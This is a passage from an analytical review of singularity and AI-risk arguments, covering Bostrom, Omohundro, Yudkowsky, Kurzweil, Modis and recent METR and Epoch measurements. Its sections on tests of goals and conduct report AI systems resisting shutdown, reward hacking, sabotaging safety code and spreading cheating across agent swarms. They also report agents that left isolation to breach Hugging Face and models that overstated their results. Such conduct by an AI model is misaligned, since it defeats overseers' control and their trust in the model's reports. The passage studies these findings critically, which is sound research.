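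Chalmers's paper drew twenty-six commentaries, about seven of which he counted as wholeheartedly sceptical. Only three of those seven addressed his argument in detail. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already required every gain to reach a minimum size. His answer is logically correct, but McDermott could still doubt that real gains would be that large.

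Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade and culture develops as well, so intelligence would become very high anyway. Chalmers replied that at this pace three centuries would add 90 points, enough for AI+ at best. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer could never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers pointed out that intelligence varies enormously within a single class, from mice to Einstein, so a machine could be far more intelligent than humans without belonging to a more powerful class. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he had told them was the most promising step to attack.

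### Why intelligence would not guarantee good goals

The case for alarm depends on an argument about goals, because a superintelligence that wanted to help people would be very welcome. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn the earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom did not expect anyone to want this, but he thought a well-meaning team might make a design mistake, or the builders might deliberately make the machine serve only themselves.

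Bostrom argued that a mistake in choosing a superintelligence's top goal would last. An agent judges its options by its current goals. If its top goal is X, replacing that goal with Y would make X less likely, so the agent has no reason to do it. The same reasoning protects a good goal, which is why Bostrom put so much weight on the initial choice. He admitted that the argument need not apply to humans, who have competing desires and perhaps no top goal. It applies to a machine with an explicit, clearly ranked set of goals, which is the kind he recommended building. It fits current AI systems only loosely, because they mostly grew out of training on examples and feedback, and no engineer can point to a line of code that holds the top goal.

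At the end of the paper, Bostrom judged that the overall risk would be lowest if people built a superintelligence with great care and "as soon as possible", because it could help with other dangers, above all the misuse of nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky (2006) addressed the same question in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He thought people mistakenly imagine an AI as a kind of person. In an experiment by Barrett and Keil, volunteers read stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They still treated it much like a human being when they answered questions or retold the stories. Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a huge map with all of humanity in one tiny circle. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

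Yudkowsky also described the "giant cheesecake fallacy", which is the mistake of concluding that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them, without asking whether it would have any motive to. He applied this to pessimists too, arguing that a machine's power to wipe people out is not a reason to think that it would. In a commentary on Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", the philosopher Colin Allen took the warning to cover anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome.

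Some people told Yudkowsky that friendly AI was impossible because a clever machine would rewrite any limits placed on it. He thought this objection made the same fallacy, because being able to change one's motives is different from wanting to. As an example, he said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder. A machine could still change its motives by accident, and he hoped that machines might check their own modifications by formal proof, as engineers check computer chips. He offered this as one possible method and did not claim to have worked it out.

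Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is very hard to refute because it is only about what is possible, so a kind superintelligence would not be evidence against it. An argument that superintelligence is a real danger also needs the premise that builders are likely to miss the goals they aim at. If machines reliably became kinder as they became more capable, without being trained to, that would be evidence against this premise. Neither Bostrom in 2003 nor Yudkowsky in 2006 proposed this test.

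Yudkowsky expected builders to fail by piling up algorithms that worked, without understanding the combined system, and then trusting it to be friendly based on a vague hope. In the same passage, he compared the early belief in intelligent neural networks to alchemy. He underestimated neural networks, which became the main route to capable AI. But his description of builders who get results without deeply understanding their systems fits that route rather well.

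### Why a chess machine might resist the off switch

Omohundro tried to draw definite conclusions about machines whose goals nobody knows. Omohundro (2009) posted *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In it, he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system works inside. He then asked what a sufficiently powerful system of this kind would do if its only goal were to play chess.

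Omohundro argued that a machine whose goal was to play chess would have several tendencies, which he called drives. It would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because once off it would play no more chess. It would try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with nearly any goal, and it would have no built-in concern for whom it hurt. It would try to improve itself, because a better algorithm would improve all its later play. It would also guard its goals, because a change to them would spoil its whole future by its present standards. Omohundro compared the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

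He supported this with a theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. According to the theorem, an agent is open to losses of this sort unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single scale of preferences, called a utility function. A machine able to inspect itself would have an incentive to remove such weaknesses, provided this did not take too many resources.

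Omohundro listed some exceptions. One, which Shulman had pointed out, was that a machine might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals as a deterrent. Omohundro also discussed badly defined goals. If the chess machine's goal is to raise the number of wins recorded in its internal register, it can raise that number without playing chess. He thought builders could avoid this by defining the goal as what they wanted to happen in the world. That advice was sound, but engineers later found it very hard to follow.

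The words "sufficiently powerful" make the claim hard to test, because whenever a system lets people switch it off, a defender can say that it was not powerful enough. A fair test would check whether systems, as they become better at planning, more often resist shutdown when it would prevent them from achieving their goal. If they stayed indifferent to shutdown, that would count against the claim. Omohundro's talk contained no such test. Yudkowsky and colleagues made testing harder still when they argued that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was powerful enough to stop imitating. That may be true, but anyone who accepts it has to discount good behaviour as evidence of safety, and should say in advance by how much.

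### Who would choose the goals

Some people who accepted the danger thought the Institute had misunderstood its source. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, sent two mailing lists the message that became Hibbard (2003), *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. The Institute had written that any regulations Congress passed would probably be unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle friendliness well. Hibbard replied that the companies and governments that owned the most powerful systems would decide their goals, and would choose profit or political and military power. These systems would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He argued that only a strong public movement, working through regulation and an agency to enforce it, could make the owners choose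 differently.

He also objected on technical grounds that the guidelines did not rigorously define "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a wealthy owner could define them to suit itself. He said the Institute's full definition of friendliness required a machine that already understood most human beings in great depth, and so did not specify what should guide the machine until then. He also thought the Institute's model of intelligence gave too little weight to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

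Hibbard was right about who would own the machines, and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but his criticism does not refute the argument about goals. A company can build a machine that pursues profit only if it knows how to give a machine a chosen goal, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew how. Yudkowsky and colleagues also thought that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce, because the benefits of AI and the advantage over competitors would tempt countries to break it. Rendall and colleagues combined the two worries, arguing that a race between the United States and China would encourage both sides to neglect safety and that the winner might then lose control of what it had built.

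### Whether one project could race ahead

Hanson disputed a different part of the forecast, the sudden local takeoff in which one project's machine improves itself so fast that it overpowers the rest of the world before anyone can catch up. He and Yudkowsky called this "foom" and argued about it for weeks in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The Institute, renamed by the time of publication, collected the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

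Hanson thought this unlikely. Growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, but both times the new methods spread beyond any small group. He argued that most progress comes from many small improvements that people copy, sell and combine. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools, including the mouse, partly to help itself build better tools. If the takeoff argument were right, the team should have pulled further and further ahead, but it did not.

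Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not changed Engelbart's brain, and that a machine able to redesign the part of itself that does the designing would be unprecedented. He pointed out that humans have far more power over the world than chimpanzees, even though their brains are fairly similar. Hanson objected to the method. He wanted forecasters to rely on theories that had already explained past data well, such as those of economic growth, and he distrusted new abstractions like "recursion" that had no such record. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that no mind had rewritten itself before, so any theory fitted to history would leave out the factor that matters.

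Comparing analogies cannot settle this, but the two views lead to different expectations. If several projects stay close together for years, that supports Hanson, while one project pulling far ahead of the rest would support Yudkowsky. So far, large companies with enormous budgets have built the leading systems, and rivals have usually matched an advance before long, which looks more like what Hanson expected. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once a machine can redesign itself with little human help, and nobody has reached that stage.

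The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest later case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). He argued that the hypothesis requires growth to continue at a remarkable rate for a long time, and that its supporters have given too little evidence for this. Good ideas become harder to find. By one well-known estimate, doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A process also moves only as fast as its slowest part, so faster thinking helps little if experiments or chip factories cannot keep up. And exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Rendall and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, list his paper among what might be the strongest arguments against it.

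Thorstad made a sustained attack on the proportionality thesis, which the commentators of 2012 had not done. Defenders can still answer with Bostrom's earlier point that once an artificial mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware. If ideas become 18 times harder to find but the supply of researchers grows a thousandfold, progress still speeds up. Whether this answer works depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and on how much the work requires things that nobody can copy, such as factories and time.

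### Tests of goals and conduct

Evidence could reduce much of the disagreement about these dangers. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Among 209 conclusions about existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over causes and predictions, and seldom over present facts. About a third of all the causal claims in the collection were implicit, so speakers were still leaving out the kind of step Nordmann had looked for. The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and human coders checked the models' work for only thirty speakers.

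Engineers now face a practical version of Omohundro's chess register problem. They call it reward hacking, when a system gets a high score in a way its makers did not intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR thought the difference might be because o3 could see how the research tasks were scored.

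In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether such cheating spreads to other conduct. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating earned reward. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, most of the wider bad behaviour disappeared. This supports the claim that builders can miss the goals they aim at by a wide margin. It also shows that a small change in training can have a large effect, which the writers of the 2000s did not foresee.

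*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) tested whether thirteen models would interfere with a shutdown. The models worked on simple tasks and learned that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes interfered. One did so in up to 97% of trials with some prompt wordings, despite an explicit instruction not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the models they tested stopped resisting.

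Both results can be right, because models differ and so did the instructions. The resistance took the form Omohundro predicted, since the models interfered with something that would have stopped them from finishing a task. But on his account, a strong planner should resist however the instructions are worded. The wording had a strong effect, which suggests a trained habit of completing tasks at least as much as a calculation about survival. The results also don't show whether resistance grows with ability, because they cover only thirteen models from one period.

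In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Vaid studied groups of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, and registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

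These results are bad news for safety, but they do not fit the older theory well. Bostrom and Omohundro described a single machine that guards its goals against change, whereas Vaid's agents changed their conduct after watching a neighbour. The experiments do not show whether present systems lack the stable goals the theory assumes, or have some deeper goal, such as a high score, and learn from one another how to reach it.

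In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

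The agents harmed an outside organisation while pursuing an unrelated goal, apparently without ill will. This resembles the indifference that Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned of, but their warning concerned a superintelligence, and these agents were already engaged in hacking exercises. The incident also had no control group. It shows that such conduct can happen, but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

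### Tests of self-improvement

Researchers have also begun to make estimates that bear on Good's argument. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the estimate on trust.

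A doubling could be the early part of an intelligence explosion or the effect of a very useful tool before returns diminish. One comparison between two periods cannot show whether each gain leads to another of at least the same size, as the proportionality thesis claims. Testing that would take a series of such measurements, ideally with the number of researchers and computing power held constant. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell a better answer from a worse one, and much of research is not like that.

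Epoch AI, a research group, tested a harder part of the work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. This was a single problem, and models change quickly. Still, in October 2026 AI could more easily speed up research that people directed than replace the people who had the ideas, which is roughly what one would expect from Thorstad's point about bottlenecks.

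Good's claim that machines would help to build better machines has therefore gained support, and so has the claim that a machine can end up with goals its builders did not intend. Nobody has yet tested what a machine cleverer than every human designer would do if it were given the job of designing its successor, or whether a machine that rewrites itself would keep its goals, as Bostrom and Omohundro argued it would. A weaker system's good behavior is only indirect evidence about how a stronger one would behave.

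Koçak and colleagues compared the reasoning of two AI researchers, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. The two agreed about the present state of the technology, and both considered human extinction unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people will be able to recover from failures. Nobody can safely test the largest failures. Investigators could still reconstruct what the agents had done after the break-in at Hugging Face, but that is weak evidence about a machine able to stop the investigators.

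## Timelines drawn from growth curves

Those experiments don't give a date for superintelligence. Kurzweil took his dates from graphs. He plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought over the years, estimated how much computing a human brain does, and found the year the curve would reach that amount. Some forecasters still work this way, but they plot the performance of AI systems instead of computing per dollar.

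### From the price of computing to a date

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution uses the products of each stage to make the next, and that technology continues this process, so progress keeps speeding up. For computing, he compared 49 machines by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, starting with the tabulators of the 1890 US census. On a graph where each step up the axis multiplies by ten, ordinary exponential growth makes a straight line. His points curved upwards because the doubling time had shortened from three years before 1950 to two years by the mid-1960s and about one year by 2001.

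Kurzweil explained this with a small model, which he set out again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book. In the model, computing power is proportional to *W*, the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to computing power. So *W* grows at a rate proportional to itself, or exponentially. Kurzweil then added that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. He called the result a double exponential.

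The outcome depends heavily on the form of the equation. Suppose knowledge, *W*, grows at a rate proportional to *W* raised to some power *a*. If *a* is 1, growth is exponential. If *a* is even slightly above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil noted this result and rejected it because matter and energy appear to be finite. If *a* is below 1, growth is slower than any exponential, which is roughly what one would expect if ideas become harder to find, as Thorstad argued. Kurzweil had no direct measurement of knowledge, so he based his case for the double exponential on how well it fitted the price data.

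The formula he fitted was:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula gives about 2.5 billion for the year 2000. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, which he thought enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. The curve reaches 10¹⁶ around 2023. By 2049, $1,000 would buy as much computing as ten billion human brains.

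Kurzweil wrote that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move the date by relatively few years. The table tests this claim by raising and lowering the estimate by a factor of 1,000, and by replacing his accelerating curve with steady doubling from its value in 2000.

| Calculations per second needed | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
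|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2013 | 2012 | 2024 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2022 | 2044 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2032 | 2032 | 2064 |

Kurzweil was right that, on his own curve, a brain 1,000 times harder to match delays the date by only about nine years, because a factor of 1,000 is ten doublings and he expected about one a year. But the date depends more on the growth rate than on the brain estimate. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the 2023 date becomes 2044 with the same brain estimate. Kurzweil also assumed that after 2000 the relevant calculations would be simpler and at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. By his own reckoning, this assumption brought the date forward by about six years.

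All these dates are for hardware, which Kurzweil called "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claim that an AI will do everything a human can by 2029, and his forecast that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Both forecasts need an argument about software as well as the price curve.

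### Whether innovation has sped up at all

Nordmann denied that technological progress had accelerated. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the spread of computers. He thought the birth-control pill had mattered as much as computers, but it was not improving at an accelerating speed. He knew that charts of productivity rise steeply after about 1750, but he attributed this to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour.

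TomC, the reader who had objected that Nordmann ignored self-improving AI, said he had started with the same impression. He changed his mind when he tried to list the technologies that had changed people's lives since about 1957 and the list became very long. Neither he nor Nordmann had a rule for what to count, so the comparison cannot settle much.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil plotted major events in biological and technological history, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He put the time until the next event on one logarithmic axis and the time before the present on the other. The points lay close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking toward the present. He combined fifteen lists compiled by others, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and argued that the acceleration therefore did not depend on his own choice of events.

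The physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis had collected those lists and thought Kurzweil had misused them. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explained that one list consisted of his own guesses and that he had supplied all the dates in another. The other twelve lists had heavily influenced both. One source was a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

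Modis later raised a more basic doubt in an afterthought to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). He suggested that the acceleration might be an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Important events could happen at a steady rate while historians record ten from the last century, ten from the nine centuries before it and ten from the nine thousand years before that. The gaps between recorded events would then widen in proportion to their age, and Kurzweil's graph would show a straight line even though the rate of events had never changed. This objection doesn't apply to the data on computer prices, which don't depend on people remembering or ranking events.

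Modis also used the milestones to make forecasts. An exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change by about 2022. An S-shaped curve put the next one in 2033. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reported that none of the exponential's milestones had appeared. That is weak evidence against Kurzweil, since Modis had admitted that the date of infinite change could easily be off by more than 20 years. Modis also decided what counted as a milestone. He thought the one due around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields, and someone else could say that this cluster had already begun.

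### Where the growth stops

Moore's Law had predicted the progress of computer chips very well, but Nordmann thought this was partly because the industry had adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep to it. Randy Isaac, an IBM scientist, had made a similar suggestion earlier. Kurzweil replied in his 2001 essay that computing had become cheaper through four earlier technologies, from electromechanical calculators to separate transistors, long before anyone had a plan for integrated circuits. This is a good answer to the claim that the trend is only the result of a plan. But computing power per dollar grew much more slowly in the early decades, and Kurzweil's dates require the faster recent pace, which may well depend on how much companies are willing to spend.

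Nordmann also complained that believers applied the growth curve for chips to biotechnology and the sciences of the mind. In his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil had explained why he expected some trends to last and others to stop. He argued that dinosaurs stopped getting bigger because a larger body is not always an advantage, whereas cheaper and faster technology always is. This explains why people keep wanting progress but not why they would keep getting it, since people have also long wanted a cure for cancer without finding one.

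Modis argued that no growth in nature stays exponential. It follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, in which the rate of growth depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left:

X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth reaches half the ceiling, and α sets the steepness. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is approximately the exponential M × e^(α(t − t₀)). Dividing this exponential by the logistic gives 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the exponential is about 1% too high. At 10% it is 11% too high, at 25% it is 33% too high, and at the halfway point it is double the true value.

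So a forecaster whose data stop at a tenth of the ceiling has to detect an 11% difference, and the differences at earlier points are smaller. Real data on something like computer prices usually scatter by more than that. Detecting the difference is even harder in practice, because fitting an exponential adjusts its slope to the data, which hides part of the gap. Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative US oil production about as well as an S-curve did until 1951, when the total had reached about 20% of its eventual ceiling.

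Early data are an equally poor guide to the ceiling. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population in the twentieth century and got a ceiling of about 9 billion. When he used data going back to the time of Christ, he got 1.75 trillion. His S-curves were sometimes accurate. One fitted to US AIDS deaths up to 1988 correctly showed them levelling off by the mid-1990s, when many people expected much worse. But in 2012 he expected transistors per processor to rise less than eightfold before reaching a limit. Nvidia's largest chip had about 7 billion transistors that year and 80 billion in 2022.

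Modis also tried to estimate how much growth remained from Kurzweil's statement that many trends were near the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes explosive. He compared cases such as oil and population and concluded that growth beyond the knee could be no more than a factor of 100, and later that it was more like ten. But an exponential has no knee. As Modis himself showed, the apparent knee moves when the graph's scale changes. In his population example, it came at 8% or 28% of the ceiling, depending on when one thought the explosion had begun, so an estimate of the ceiling based on it is not worth much.

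Kurzweil replied to Modis in the same volume, Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). He said he had himself pointed out that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that another takes over when it nears its limit, so the total keeps growing exponentially. He dismissed economic output, AIDS and car accidents as irrelevant because they are not information technologies. He calculated from the physics of computation that price-performance could still improve by a factor of trillions.

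Some of Kurzweil's reply was fair, because Modis had admitted giving up on the book at about page 150, shortly after the start of its chapter on software, and then criticised Kurzweil for equating intelligence with speed. But Kurzweil could not easily drop economic output from his argument. His book included a graph of it, and its appendix said that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow exponentially. One of Modis's main points was that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, but progress can stop well short of the physical limits of computing if nobody finds the next technology or wants to pay for it.

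Vinge, commenting on the same chapter, asked whether computing and software would reach the level needed for superhuman intelligence before growth stopped. Modis's own figures suggest that the hardware would. In 2006 he argued that even if the trend continued to 2045, the most powerful computers would never exceed 10²⁵ calculations per second. That limit is far below the 10⁵⁰ that Kurzweil eventually expected, but a million times his higher estimate for the brain. The S-curve is therefore only a weak objection to machines that can do what people do, although it is a strong objection to unlimited growth.

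### Nordmann's example, fourteen years on

Nordmann used the brain-computer interfaces that help paralysed people communicate to show how foolish extrapolation could be. These interfaces could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, which he counted as five letters, by 2006. Extrapolating from that progress would have them matching the speed of speech by 2020.

Two points do not determine a rate of progress. A straight line through them rises by 9.5 bits a year and reaches 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. An exponential multiplies by 20 every four years and reaches 1.4 million bits a minute. Neither matches the prediction Nordmann mocked. People speak at about 160 words a minute, which is about 7,700 bits if a word is five letters and a space and each character takes 8 bits, as in his example. The exponential passes this figure in 2013, and the straight line would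 take about eight centuries. The speed would have to double every 22 months, the pace of Moore's Law, to rise from 40 bits a minute in 2006 to match speech in 2020. If the prediction came from Moore's Law, it was a very clear case of the borrowing Nordmann complained about.

In *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting* (2021), Willett and colleagues reported that a man with a paralysed hand had produced 90 characters a minute by attempting to write. Electrodes in his brain recorded the activity, and software turned it into letters with about 94% accuracy before autocorrection. By Nordmann's count, that is 720 bits a minute. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), they reported 62 words a minute, or about 3,000 bits, from a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. The system got about one word in four wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

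The handwriting result is about four times the straight-line figure for 2020, and the exponential is about 2,000 times too high. The straight line gives 202 bits for 2023. The speech result is further above the line but still far below the exponential. Progress was therefore faster than linear and far slower than the early exponential. But the exact ratios mean little. Nordmann did not say which devices produced his two figures, and the devices may have been quite different. Each later result came from one person with implanted electrodes. Counting 8 bits for every letter also overstates the information sent, since letters are partly predictable and some were wrong.

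Nordmann was right about the curve but explained its limits less well. He thought the main obstacle was the great concentration needed to send each bit, and that removing it would require knowing much more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain events. Willett and colleagues made the task easier without reading thoughts. Their participants attempted familiar hand or mouth movements, and a learning algorithm identified the intended letters or sounds.

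### Today's curves

Kurzweil's curve measured the cost of computers, whereas two of the best-known curves today measure what AI systems can do, which avoids the gap between hardware and software in his argument. One is METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long each of a set of tasks, mainly in software, takes a human expert, then test how a system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. At the start of 2026, the highest time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

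The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, with a long-run doubling time of about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days. But *METR Time Horizons* calculated from the new figures that recent growth was about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. A five-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in 4.6 years if it doubled every 196 days and in 2.6 years if it doubled every 110. The same piece forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once a type of training that had recently driven progress took up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

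As models have improved, the test has become less able to measure the best ones. *How to game the METR plot* objected that METR had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models were during 2025, and that companies could train for these tasks because their topics were public. METR increased its number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. METR now warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable.

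When a model passes nearly every task, its horizon depends less on the data and more on the curve researchers fit to them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the fitting had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. That error is small for a quantity that doubles in months. A different choice of curve can have a much larger effect, as in the post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, whose title figure equals about 840,000 years. This is Modis's problem again, since there are almost no data in this range to show which curve is right.

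Epoch AI found that most single tests are saturated within one to three years. Partly for this reason, it built its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale for comparing old and new models. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. The trend is an average, and individual models can score above or below it. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, one of those first reasoning models, a score of about 137. A rise of 14 points a year from there would reach about 145 in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147.

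Progress looks linear on Epoch's scale and exponential on METR's, though both organisations are describing many of the same models. The curves differ because METR measures in hours of expert work, which mean something outside the test, while a point on Epoch's index has meaning only in comparison with other scores. The shape of a curve therefore cannot show by itself whether AI is improving explosively. METR's time horizon does partly answer Lanier's complaint that software, unlike hardware, was not getting better in any regular way, because it gives "twice as good" a definite meaning, at least for tasks with a clear result.

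At least two recent forecasts of measures like these were too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher found that forecasts made in January 2026 for the whole year already looked much too conservative a month later. Another group measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning, and used data up to April 2026 to predict that the horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's new model at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Nordmann and Modis had warned mainly about the opposite error. However, these forecasts cover only a year or two, and growth along an S-curve still far below its ceiling could exceed them just as easily.

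Nordmann's objection to carrying a curve from one field to another still applies. METR's tasks are self-contained and have checkable results. In a discussion headed *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one contributor pointed out that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained. It depends on colleagues, changing instructions and unwritten knowledge. A forecaster who infers from a working year on METR's scale that a machine can replace an employee for a year is assuming that progress on self-contained tasks will carry over to work that is not self-contained.

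## Probabilities built from judgement

Kurzweil's curve gave a single date for each level of computing, and readers had to guess how much to trust each date. The Singularity Institute tried to replace such dates with probabilities, so that forecasters had to say how unsure they were. Of everything the defenders offered, this could most plausibly be called a method. But the probabilities came from people's judgement, and critics doubted that they meant anything.

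### The Uncertain Future

The Uncertain Future was a website where visitors answered questions about technology and saw a graph of when human-level AI would arrive if their answers were right. Seven people built it, mostly in the summer of 2008, according to *Uncertain Future*, the Singularity Institute's note accompanying the site's code. The Institute announced the site's release in December 2009.

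Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) explained why they built it in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. They argued that trend curves can fail when conditions change, that people who describe the future in detail tend to become too confident in what they can easily picture, and that the best-known futurists concentrate on one scenario. They also complained that Kurzweil gave ranges for his predictions, including his dates for AI, without attaching probabilities to them. The criticism is fair, because a forecaster who says "between 2020 and 2040" may be 50% sure or 99% sure. If AI arrives in 2045, the forecast was a bad mistake only if the forecaster was 99% sure.

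The site's home page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the problem into four parts: whether human-level AI is possible at all, how long it would take if nothing unusual happened, how a nuclear war or other catastrophe would affect the research, and whether brain enhancement might speed it up. Users entered their beliefs as distributions. For the end of Moore's Law, for example, they chose a central year and a spread around it rather than a single year. The program combined the answers in a Bayes net, a model that calculates the probability of each event from the events it depends on.

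One of the site's technical pages, *A5 Math*, sets out the calculation for AI copied from the brain:

P(copied AI by year t) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough knowledge of the brain by t)

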